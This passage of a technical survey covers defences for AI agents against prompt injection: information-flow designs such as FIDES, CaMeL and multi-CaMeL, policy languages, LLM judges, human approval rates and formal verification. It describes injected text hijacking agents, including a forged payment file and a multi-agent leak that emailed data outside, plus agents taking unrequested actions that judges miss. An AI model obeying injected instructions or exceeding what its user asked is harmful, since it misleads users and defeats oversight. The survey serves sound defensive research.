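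Sometimes the planner needs a small piece of information from the hidden text, such as whether an email requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker who controls the email could change that answer but couldn't use it to pass on instructions. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries three. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could allow such small answers even when they come from untrusted text. This seems reasonable for booking a meeting, but a yes-or-no answer could also determine whether a loan is approved.

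The FIDES planner can adapt as it goes, so it suits tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds. CaMeL's planner has to anticipate every branch and needs an exact description of each tool's output before seeing any, but anyone can inspect its full plan before it runs. The confidentiality guarantees also differ. FIDES stops secret data from going directly into a forbidden message, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secret. Costa and colleagues accept this because full noninterference would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something secret.

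Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treats output from unlabelled tools as trusted and public. Forgetting to label one tool can therefore let an injected instruction through with no warning. Developers can also set the framework to request human approval for a forbidden action instead of blocking it, and the guarantee then depends on the approver's judgement.

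### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The tests measure how many tasks an agent completes and how often text planted in its data gets it to do what an attacker wants.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o, a model now far behind the best available. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that puts everything it reads into one conversation. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed when there was no attack and, from separate runs, the number of attacks that succeeded.

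| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

No attack broke the policies with either agent, but AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues excluded such cases after inspecting them, for example because the attack changed only the wording of a text or because the policy permitted the action. The zeros therefore count only attacks that broke the policies, and attackers may still have achieved something without breaking them.

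Security reduced the number of tasks completed. Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without policies, while FIDES completed 50% with them. But turning the policies on lowered FIDES's completion rate much less than the basic agent's, because hidden text doesn't make the rest of the conversation untrusted. Better models also helped. Under its policies, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 and 41% with GPT-4o.

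Some of the loss comes from tasks where the agent must see some data before it can know which actions to take. These make up about 43% of the tasks in banking and Slack, 10% in travel and 5% in workspace. An agent that mainly looks things up and forwards them should therefore lose less than one that handles requests arriving by email.

AgentDojo also uses a fixed set of attack texts, so a defence can do well by recognising them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with attacks that adapt to the agent. On GPT-4o-mini, a classifier designed to detect injections stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, but only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, did the same against adaptive attacks. This is good evidence that controlling actions is a more reliable defence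 than recognising attacks.

### CaMeL with its policies on and off

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL in 2026 to measure how much its policies hinder the agent. They ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times and paired each task with nine attacks. They also tested their own agent, Randori, written in LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label. The table shows the two models they used for both systems.

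| Design | GPT-5.2: tasks completed | GPT-5.2: successful attacks | MiMo-v2.5: tasks completed | MiMo-v2.5: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | not tested | not tested | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

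Turning on CaMeL's policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but cut task completion from about 69% to 37.5%. Only 5 of 622 attacks had succeeded without the policies. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the plan for the task would never include, so writing the plan in advance was usually enough to stop it. The policies matter when the plan already contains the action that the attacker wants and the attacker only has to change the data. AgentDojo has fewer such cases, but a real attacker could concentrate on them, so these results may understate the policies' benefit.

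Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a system with policies similar to CaMeL's, which also became less useful with its policies on. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without the policies and 8 with them. All these figures are rough because each comes from only a few tasks. The margin of error for CaMeL's 37.5% is about 27 percentage points either way.

Randori also writes its plan before it reads any real data. It tests the plan in a simulated bank, where all the data is harmless, and corrects the plan until it works. It then runs the plan on the real accounts, so it doesn't need CaMeL's untracked restarts.

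The planner can also *endorse* a value from an untrusted source, which means marking it as trusted. For instance, a plan to pay a bill might endorse the amount and account number it will read from the bill. Garby and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets, but endorsing a value does remove the protection against untrusted influence on that value. Randori completed fewer tasks without endorsement.

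Randori's results look much better than those of CaMeL with policies, but Randori implements only some of those policies, and its planner decides for itself what to endorse. A planner that endorsed everything would complete more tasks but lose much of its protection against injected data. Endorsements appear in the plan, so a company could review them or limit which values a plan may endorse.

### When the user asks the agent to follow a document

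Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. Without endorsement, Randori blocked this attack, but it also couldn't pay the genuine bill. The original CaMeL paper reported a successful attack of the same kind and classified it as outside those CaMeL is meant to stop. FIDES refuses many banking tasks of this type because reading the file makes the planner's later decisions untrusted.

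An even broader request is to read a file and follow its instructions. With its policies off, CaMeL sometimes responded by writing a plan that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. CaMeL wrote the plan from the user's request alone, as the design requires, but the plan still gave the file's author control over the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded this way.

Garby and colleagues regard these cases as a limit of any defence based on where data comes from, and they are right for requests this broad. If a genuine invoice and a forged one could each arrive in the same shared folder, a system that checks only their origin has to treat them alike. If it uses the invoice to determine who gets paid, the forger can get paid, but if it doesn't, the real supplier goes unpaid. Telling the invoices apart requires judging their content, and if a language model does that, its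 judgement is best effort.

The limit is less severe when the user gives the document a narrower role. The office company could let an invoice set the amount, up to $5,000, but require the payee's account to be on its list of approved suppliers. A forged invoice could then cause an overpayment to an approved supplier, but not a payment to a stranger. The company could also label invoices by how they arrived, so that one from a supplier's verified account was trusted more than one from an unknown sender.

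A request like "deal with whatever this email asks for" can't be restricted this way without changing what the user wants. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the task let the content determine the action than when the user named it. They also note that people typically leave details for their agents to fill in. Companies may therefore have to choose between asking users for more precise requests and accepting some risk.

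### Checking the plan before it runs

Because CaMeL plans everything in advance, software can also check before the first action whether the plan meets some duties. For example, it can check whether every path through the plan closes a ticket that the agent opens. A monitor that can only block actions can't guarantee that the agent eventually closes the ticket.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL that Nikolaou and colleagues released in 2026, does this. It converts the plan into a finite set of states with transitions between them, then gives this model to a program called a model checker. The rule about tickets looks like this:

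AG(ticket opened ⇒ AF(ticket resolved or escalated))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". If the plan breaks the rule, the model checker returns a path that violates it. CaMeLoT explains the problem to the privileged model, which can revise the plan. No tool has run at this stage, so there is nothing to undo. The check is feasible partly because CaMeL's restricted Python excludes open-ended loops.

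CaMeLoT can fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. The other six depend on facts available only during the run, such as who currently has access to a file, so CaMeL still checks those policies before each call. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on the 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. In 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. In 59 of the other 75, the systems agreed on whether to allow or block the plan.

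Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT and a simplified version of CaMeL on seven unsafe plans in a simulated security team. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and the simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL wasn't designed to express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often a company would need it.

CaMeLoT checks the agent's plan but can't guarantee that each step will succeed. For example, a plan may include closing the ticket, but the ticket system could be down when the agent reaches that step. CaMeLoT also blocks some harmless plans because it simplifies loops and treats any data of uncertain origin as untrusted.

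A plan can also satisfy every rule without doing what the user asked. In an optional step, a language model lists the actions the request requires, and CaMeLoT checks that the plan includes them. The model identified exactly the right actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. This check could catch many incomplete plans, but a mistake in the list would make CaMeLoT require the wrong action.

### Several agents working together

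Companies often split work among several agents, with a coordinator that passes tasks to specialists. In their bank experiment, Li and Wang found that facts can get lost when one agent summarises its work for another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that trust labels can get lost too, even when every agent runs CaMeL.

One experiment used a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, all running GPT-5.2. The task was to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted text in the database. The database agent and the coordinator both treated this text as data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator then included the summary in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request. The messaging agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outside address. The system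 as a whole broke CaMeL's guarantee even though each agent had kept it for its own actions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness affects practically any system in which agents pass each other tasks this way and at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so agents have to pass such data in the variables. The variables keep their labels, and the receiving agent's planner can't read them.

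They tested this on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks per model and no policies on data:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents exploited the gap between agents, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. The test can't show any benefit for GPT-5.5, because no attack succeeded even without CaMeL. The design could still help protect strong models, since the test used fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every leading model tested.

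These designs reduce agents' usefulness less as models improve. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Most of the failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before it saw the data. A better model can anticipate more possibilities, but not a step that nobody could have foreseen. These figures also exclude the effect of data policies, which accounted for most of CaMeL's losses in the banking tests.

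Multi-CaMeL covers only systems in which each agent takes instructions from a single superior. Agents that share a memory or send messages to each other as equals would need labels on those channels too. Multi-CaMeL also extends CaMeL's interpreter, so untrusted data could still end up in an instruction without its label until someone fixes the tracking flaw that Garby and colleagues found.

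## Translating laws and policies into rules a machine can check

CaMeL, FIDES and simpler gates all need a policy that software can evaluate, but companies and legislatures write their rules in prose, so somebody has to translate them. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes an example from Google in which a finance team's agent may send the quarter's results only to example.com addresses until the earnings release. This rule is nearly the same as the office company's, and turning it into code shows where translation gets difficult.

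### What a program can check

Software can compare a recipient's address with the company's domain, and the current date with the release date. Deciding whether a paragraph contains unreleased results requires interpreting its meaning, and careful readers may disagree.

Even the easy parts of a policy must be translated carefully. *Writing policies in natural language*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suggests the condition "when the email contains @example.com". Taken literally, this would accept sam@example.com.attacker.net, which an outsider could own. The rule should require every address, including those of people copied on the email, to end with @example.com. Someone also has to decide whether "release" means the scheduled time or the moment of publication.

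For the part about meaning, the company could substitute something a program can read, such as "has an attachment from the results folder".

### Cedar and Rego

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for rules about who may do what. If the email tool takes one recipient and one attachment per call, the office rule might look like this in Cedar:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"send_email",
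  resource
)
when {
  context.input.attachment like "/finance/results/*" &&
  context.system.now < datetime("2027-02-10T07:00:00Z")
}
unless { context.input.recipient like "*@example.com" };
```

Until 7:00 UTC on 10 February 2027, nobody can use the tool to send a file from the results folder to an address outside the company. The agent supplies the file path, but it can't evade this restriction by giving a false one, because the tool sends whatever file is at the path it receives. However, the tool would still send a copy of a results file saved in another folder.

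Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. The office rule therefore still holds if a colleague later adds a broad permission to send email. A restriction written as a `permit` is more fragile because another `permit` can bypass it. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* translates a rule allowing refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500 into a `permit` with those two conditions. If someone adds a second `permit` for refunds without the time limit, the agent can issue them at midnight.

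Policy in AgentCore, an AWS service for controlling agents, uses Cedar. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call that passes through it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway blocks everything by default and hides tools from the agent if the rules would always deny them.

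Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* describes applying Rego rules when an agent calls its tools. Rego leaves more to the policy writer than Cedar does. If the writer forgets to set the default to "deny", Open Policy Agent returns "undefined" for a request that matches no rule, and the calling software may treat this as permission.

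### What analysis can prove about a rule set

Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests. These restrictions avoid the undecidability of arbitrary programs and let software convert a set of rules into a logical formula. The software can then check whether a claim holds for every possible request, whereas testing covers only the requests someone tries.

AWS describes several mistakes that this analysis finds. One rule permits refunds only for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum, so it never permits a refund. Another permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, so it permits them on every order. The analysis can also find a `permit` that has no effect because a `forbid` covers the same requests.

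It can also compare two versions of a rule set. In AWS's example, a company refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition that limits the refusal to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the longer rule looks stricter. The analysis shows that the new version is more permissive for discounts and unchanged for refunds.

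For the office company, analysis could prove that no rule permits anyone to email a file from the results folder to an outsider before the release, but not that all the results are in that folder.

Because Cedar evaluates one request at a time, it can't express "no sending after reading" on its own. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on what the agent did earlier. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't cover rules with these conditions.

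They are also easy to get wrong. Suppose transfers may not exceed $5,000 in total, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third. InfoQ notes that the two versions differ by a single word. Dogwood's history covers only one session, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a caller who starts a new session starts a new count.

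### How accurately language models translate rules

Few compliance officers write Cedar, so AWS also lets them describe rules in plain English. A language model translates these descriptions into Cedar, and other software checks that the resulting code refers to real tools and doesn't permit everything or deny everything. AWS says these checks make the translations significantly more accurate, but doesn't give a figure.

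In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) measured a similar process. They asked a Claude model to translate 372 access rules into Rego, first with a single prompt and then with a pipeline that split each rule into parts, checked the code and sent errors back for correction.

| Measure | Single prompt | Checked pipeline |
|---|---|---|
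| Correct translations, out of all 372 rules | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Correct translations, out of the 77 rules both attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |
| Prohibitions translated properly, out of 8 | 3 | 7 |

In most of the failures, the system produced no code for a rule, so the company at least knows the rule is missing. The wrong translations are more dangerous because they run without any error message. Some dropped a condition such as "for their team". A rule about "the assigned nurse" could become a rule about every nurse. Several prohibitions became only a default denial, which any other permission would override.

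Even the better figures may be too high. The pipeline generated its tests from its own reading of each rule, so a misreading could produce both wrong code and a test that the wrong code passes. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge this risk and plan to separate test generation from code generation.

Software also has to identify which tools a rule covers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort tools into categories such as deleting or spending, using only the tools' descriptions. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% that it should have allowed.

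Translating legal texts into code produces the same kind of silent error. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models expressed legal problems as code for a logic solver. All of Claude's code was valid, but 25.5% of its answers were wrong. *Law And Order* (2026) warns that a tax law program can run perfectly and still encode a different rule from the statute.

One way to catch translation errors is to turn the formal rule back into prose and compare it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes its 31 remaining errors as "errors of reading, not of format". In 18 of them, the system had failed to record a permission or duty as such, and the comparison caught 17 of those. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) instead compares translations by the decisions they lead to, and tests this on EU provisions with nine language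 models. A lawyer can then examine the cases where two translations lead to different decisions.

Error rates will probably fall as models improve. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that performance rose sharply with model size when models translated both the tax statutes and the facts of a case. But a better model can't determine what a rule means if its author never decided. "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three per caller or three per account. AWS advises replacing "when the amount is reasonable" with a figure such as $10,000, and someone with authority has to choose that figure.

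Other rules aren't suitable for a gate at all. AWS's translation tool sets aside a duty to act in the customer's best financial interest, because the duty doesn't refer to any particular action. The tool also rejects a rule against wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays, but only because Dogwood has no calendar. An ordinary program could easily check the date.

### A language model as the judge

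Google's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, stay in plain English instead of being translated into formal rules. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a language model compares each proposed tool call with the policy, the user's request and the conversation. If the model's verdict is "deny", the gateway removes the call before it runs.

In Google's finance example, the judge allows an email of the results to the company's controller but blocks one to an outside investor. After reading hidden text in a planning document, the agent also proposes deleting some draft forecasts, and the judge blocks that too. The two email decisions depend mainly on the addresses, so Cedar could handle them if its input identified which emails contained results. The deletion is a stronger reason to use a judge. A fixed rule could ban all deletions, but to allow only those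 the user had asked for, it would need the user's request in a form that software could compare with the proposed deletion.

Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, told Help Net Security that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model, and recommended trying the policies in a dry run before enforcing them. Complete mediation would therefore guarantee that the model evaluates every call, but not that its verdicts are correct. Mediation is also incomplete, because the system doesn't evaluate responses that the agent's model streams piece by piece.

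Kaptein and colleagues argue that a policy check must always give the same answer for the same input, since otherwise an auditor can't reproduce a decision. Google logs each verdict with the model's reasons, so an auditor can read the decision but might get a different one by running the check again. A consistent check can still be wrong, though. For example, a Cedar rule that names the wrong folder will make the same mistake every time.

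A language model judge is also a poor choice for rules that a program can check exactly. One of Google's examples bars automated refunds above $75. Cedar can compare a refund with that limit without error, while a language model will very probably get it right but could make a mistake.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a judge of this kind. Claude Code is an agent for programmers, and in auto mode a language model judges whether to approve or block its riskier actions. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so they can't mislead it.

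A quick first check, which Anthropic told to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked to 0.4%, but raised the missed share to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

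### Human approval

People who approve or reject an agent's actions also make errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared human reviewers with auto mode. In a coding exercise with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

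Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

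Yan's participants did much better. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They had far fewer approval requests to deal with than a programmer usually has, and each request described the action in plain language.

Another group in Yan's study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

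Approval requests often omit what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, shows none of the code in the script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant information may lie outside the action, for example in what the agent read earlier.

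Even attentive reviewers disagree about which agent actions are risky, so there is no shared standard for a human or machine judge to match. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged whether 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

People seem to give more thought to requests that are rare and important. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Some users surely rejected plans because they preferred a different approach, but the rejections still show that people read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

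### Exact rules that block too much, or judges that err

A company can replace a vague rule with a stricter one that software can check, but the stricter rule will block some legitimate work. For the office company, it bans all email to outsiders once the agent has opened the results folder, including the message to the caterer. Alternatively, a company can have a judge apply the vague rule, but the judge will sometimes be wrong.

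Suppose the agent would otherwise send 1,000 emails to outsiders after opening the folder, and ten of them would reveal something about the results. The strict rule blocks all 1,000. A judge with the error rates of Anthropic's early system would block about four of the 990 harmless emails and let through one or two of the revealing ones. Those rates come from programming and may not apply to emails. A company that could face prosecution over a single leak might choose the strict rule, at least for the last week before the release.

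The company can also divide the rule, so that the Cedar rule covers attachments from the results folder exactly and a judge reads the text of the remaining emails. Dogwood supports this combination by allowing a content check inside a `forbid` rule, where a mistake by the judge can't release something that another rule blocks. In AWS's example, a bank's agent can't file a dispute if a detector is at least 20% confident that the description contains a Social Security number. The bank's written rule didn't include a confidence level, so the translation tool used its default.

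## What a mathematical proof of safety assumes

A company can choose the right rule, translate it correctly and still leak its results because the program that applies the rule has a bug. Any guarantee that relies on the enforcement layer assumes that layer's code is correct. Testing makes this assumption more plausible, while a mathematical proof replaces it with other assumptions that are usually smaller and easier to check.

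### What a proof establishes

Engineers who want to prove something about a program start with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the office company's email gate, it could be:

*For every request r and time t, if the gate sends r at time t, then r has no attachment from the results folder, or every recipient is inside the company, or t is after the release.*

They then write a proof that the code meets the specification, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, checks every step. The part that does the checking is small and heavily used, so a mistake there is unlikely, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Like the automated analysis of Cedar rules, a proof covers every possible request, including an email that an attacker designed to confuse the gate.

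But a proof can't correct the specification. If the company defines an inside address as one ending in example.com and forgets the @ sign, the gate will send the results to an outsider who has registered evil-example.com, and the proof will still be valid.

The proof also needs a mathematical description of the code. Some proofs cover the source code, using a formal definition of each instruction in the programming language. Others cover the compiled program, using a model of the processor, or cover a simplified model of the whole system. The further the description is from the software that runs, the more people have to take on trust.

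### What the seL4 project proved

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in the kernel can defeat every protection that depends on it, including a sandbox around an AI agent. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose kernel follows its specification. Their kernel, also called seL4, has 8,700 lines of C code.

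The proof relates three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel should do. A more detailed specification, generated from a prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code. The proof shows that the C code *refines* the detailed specification, which in turn refines the abstract one. This means that for every step the more detailed description allows, the more abstract one allows a matching step, so the C code can never do anything that the abstract specification doesn't allow.

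The proof lets user programs do anything within their permissions, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop, and can't be subverted by malformed requests.

The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. The full proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. Larger systems could be much harder to verify, because proofs seem to grow faster than the statements they prove. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs in which the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the statement, so doubling the statement would make the proof about four times as long.

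Changes also took a lot of work. When the team added a new kind of single-use permission, they altered less than 5% of the code but needed about a person-year to repair the proof.

Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in it. The verification uncovered another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

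In 2009, the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the kernel's start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level assembly code were all correct. It has since shortened this list. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output on some types of processor, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. The team still assumes that the start-up code and some assembly code are correct. It also still has to trust devices that can write directly to memory, such as disk controllers, because a faulty one could overwrite the kernel.

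*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that later proofs also cover confidentiality. These proofs show that secrets don't leak through the channels in the hardware model, but that model leaves out timing. A program that measures how long other programs take might still learn something about their data.

The proof is still useful with these assumptions, because an engineer who wants to attack or defend seL4 can start from a short list of them instead of thousands of lines of code. The seL4 project also maintains ordinary test suites, partly to test the code that the proofs assume is correct.

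### Where verified systems fail

Researchers have checked whether assumptions of this kind hold in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. All three were distributed systems, which keep copies of the same data on several computers. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

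| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The protocols, which keep the copies consistent, are notoriously hard to get right. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year, while a deliberate search found none in the verified protocols. The comparison is loose because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users to report bugs, but the search result is still impressive.

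Most of the bugs were in the unverified code around the protocols. Verdi, for example, periodically saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one. A crash between those steps lost data. Verdi's proof assumed that saving worked, so it couldn't reveal this mistake. Verdi could also crash in code that a tool had generated from a verified program, when a long list of missing updates used up the available memory. The proof covered the program's results but not its memory use.

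Another bug in Verdi, which matters for any enforcement layer, let a client hide extra commands in one request. The server separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't mark those characters when they appeared inside a client's data. In a well-known email version of this flaw, a program copies a subject line into a message without checking it, and a line break in the subject can add a hidden recipient. The office company could prove that its gate approves only permitted recipients and still send the results to a stranger, because the proof doesn't cover the code that passes the approved message to the mail server.

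The bugs in the verification tools could have made the proofs worthless, though they didn't affect the running systems. IronFleet's build tool sometimes missed the message that the prover had crashed. It then reported that the program had passed, even if the program contained an obviously false statement.

The error in IronFleet's specification was that it didn't require the program to discard duplicate requests. The program did discard them, as most applications would expect, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn the feature off. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to include this property. If the duplicates were payment requests, a customer who relied on the proof might pay twice.

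The faulty connecting code, tools and specifications typically amounted to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for these parts that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Anyone who proves an enforcement layer correct should therefore focus much of their testing on where proved code meets unproved code.

### What McCann's proofs say about governance

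The proofs behind Mashin's design rely on a different kind of description, a model of the system in which a program can only issue directives and a wrapper decides whether to carry them out. McCann gives 454 theorems in about 12,000 lines of Rocq, a proof assistant, with no gaps accepted without proof. Most are supporting results, and McCann counts 30 as the core.

The central definition is a property called `gov_safe`, which is meant to capture the idea that a program acts only with authorisation. It uses a flag that starts as false and follows these rules:

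```
governance check, whatever the answer -> flag becomes true
effect while the flag is true         -> permitted, flag stays true
effect while the flag is false        -> not permitted
```

McCann proves in three lines that a program violates the property if it sends an email without any check. The main theorem is that every program in the model satisfies `gov_safe` when it runs inside the wrapper.

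But the property is weaker than "every effect was approved". As McCann prints the definition, a check sets the flag to true even if the answer is no, and nothing ever sets it back to false. This program therefore satisfies it:

```
ask whether the email is allowed   (answer: no)
send the email
send 1,000 more emails
```

A program doesn't even need to ask the question, because McCann's governance events include writing a log entry, which also sets the flag. The program could log that it was about to leak the results, leak them, and still count as safe under this definition.

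Mashin's wrapper doesn't allow this, because of how McCann built it. For each directive, the wrapper does the following:

```
run four checks
if they all pass: carry out the directive, then record it
otherwise: loop forever
```

A refused directive has no effect because the program never gets past the loop. In a separate theorem about a more detailed specification, McCann also proves that a refused directive causes no input or output. The design therefore does more than its headline property, `gov_safe`, requires. Anyone relying on the proofs should cite the wrapper's definition and this second theorem, because `gov_safe` would also hold for a wrapper that ignored every refusal. A stricter property could set the flag to the result of the checks and clear it after each directive. McCann's wrapper would probably satisfy it too.

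The model's definition includes complete mediation, so every theorem would remain true of the model even if the real system had a forgotten network connection.

### Testing the model against the running system

McCann connects the model to Mashin's software by testing. A 148-line reference program restates the Rocq specification in the language of the running system. The tests generate random directives and permissions, then compare the reference program's decisions with the running system's. They check seven properties on 10,000 random inputs each, and McCann reports no disagreements in the final version.

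The 188th random input exposed a bug. The specification allowed a directive to run a command, but the software refused it because one part of the program called the permission `compute.exec` and another part had no permission of that name. The bug blocked legitimate work but leaked nothing. Ordinary tests of each part had missed it because both parts worked correctly on their own.

Finding the bug is good evidence that the method is useful. But if 10,000 random inputs produce no disagreement, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% at the usual 95% confidence level, and an attacker wouldn't choose inputs at random. McCann also describes the tests inconsistently, in the main text as a comparison with the running system, and in the list of limitations as covering a reference interpreter and not the running system directly. McCann adds that the component that makes the decisions contains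 code generated from the Rocq proofs, which would narrow the gap, but the software around that component is still unproved.

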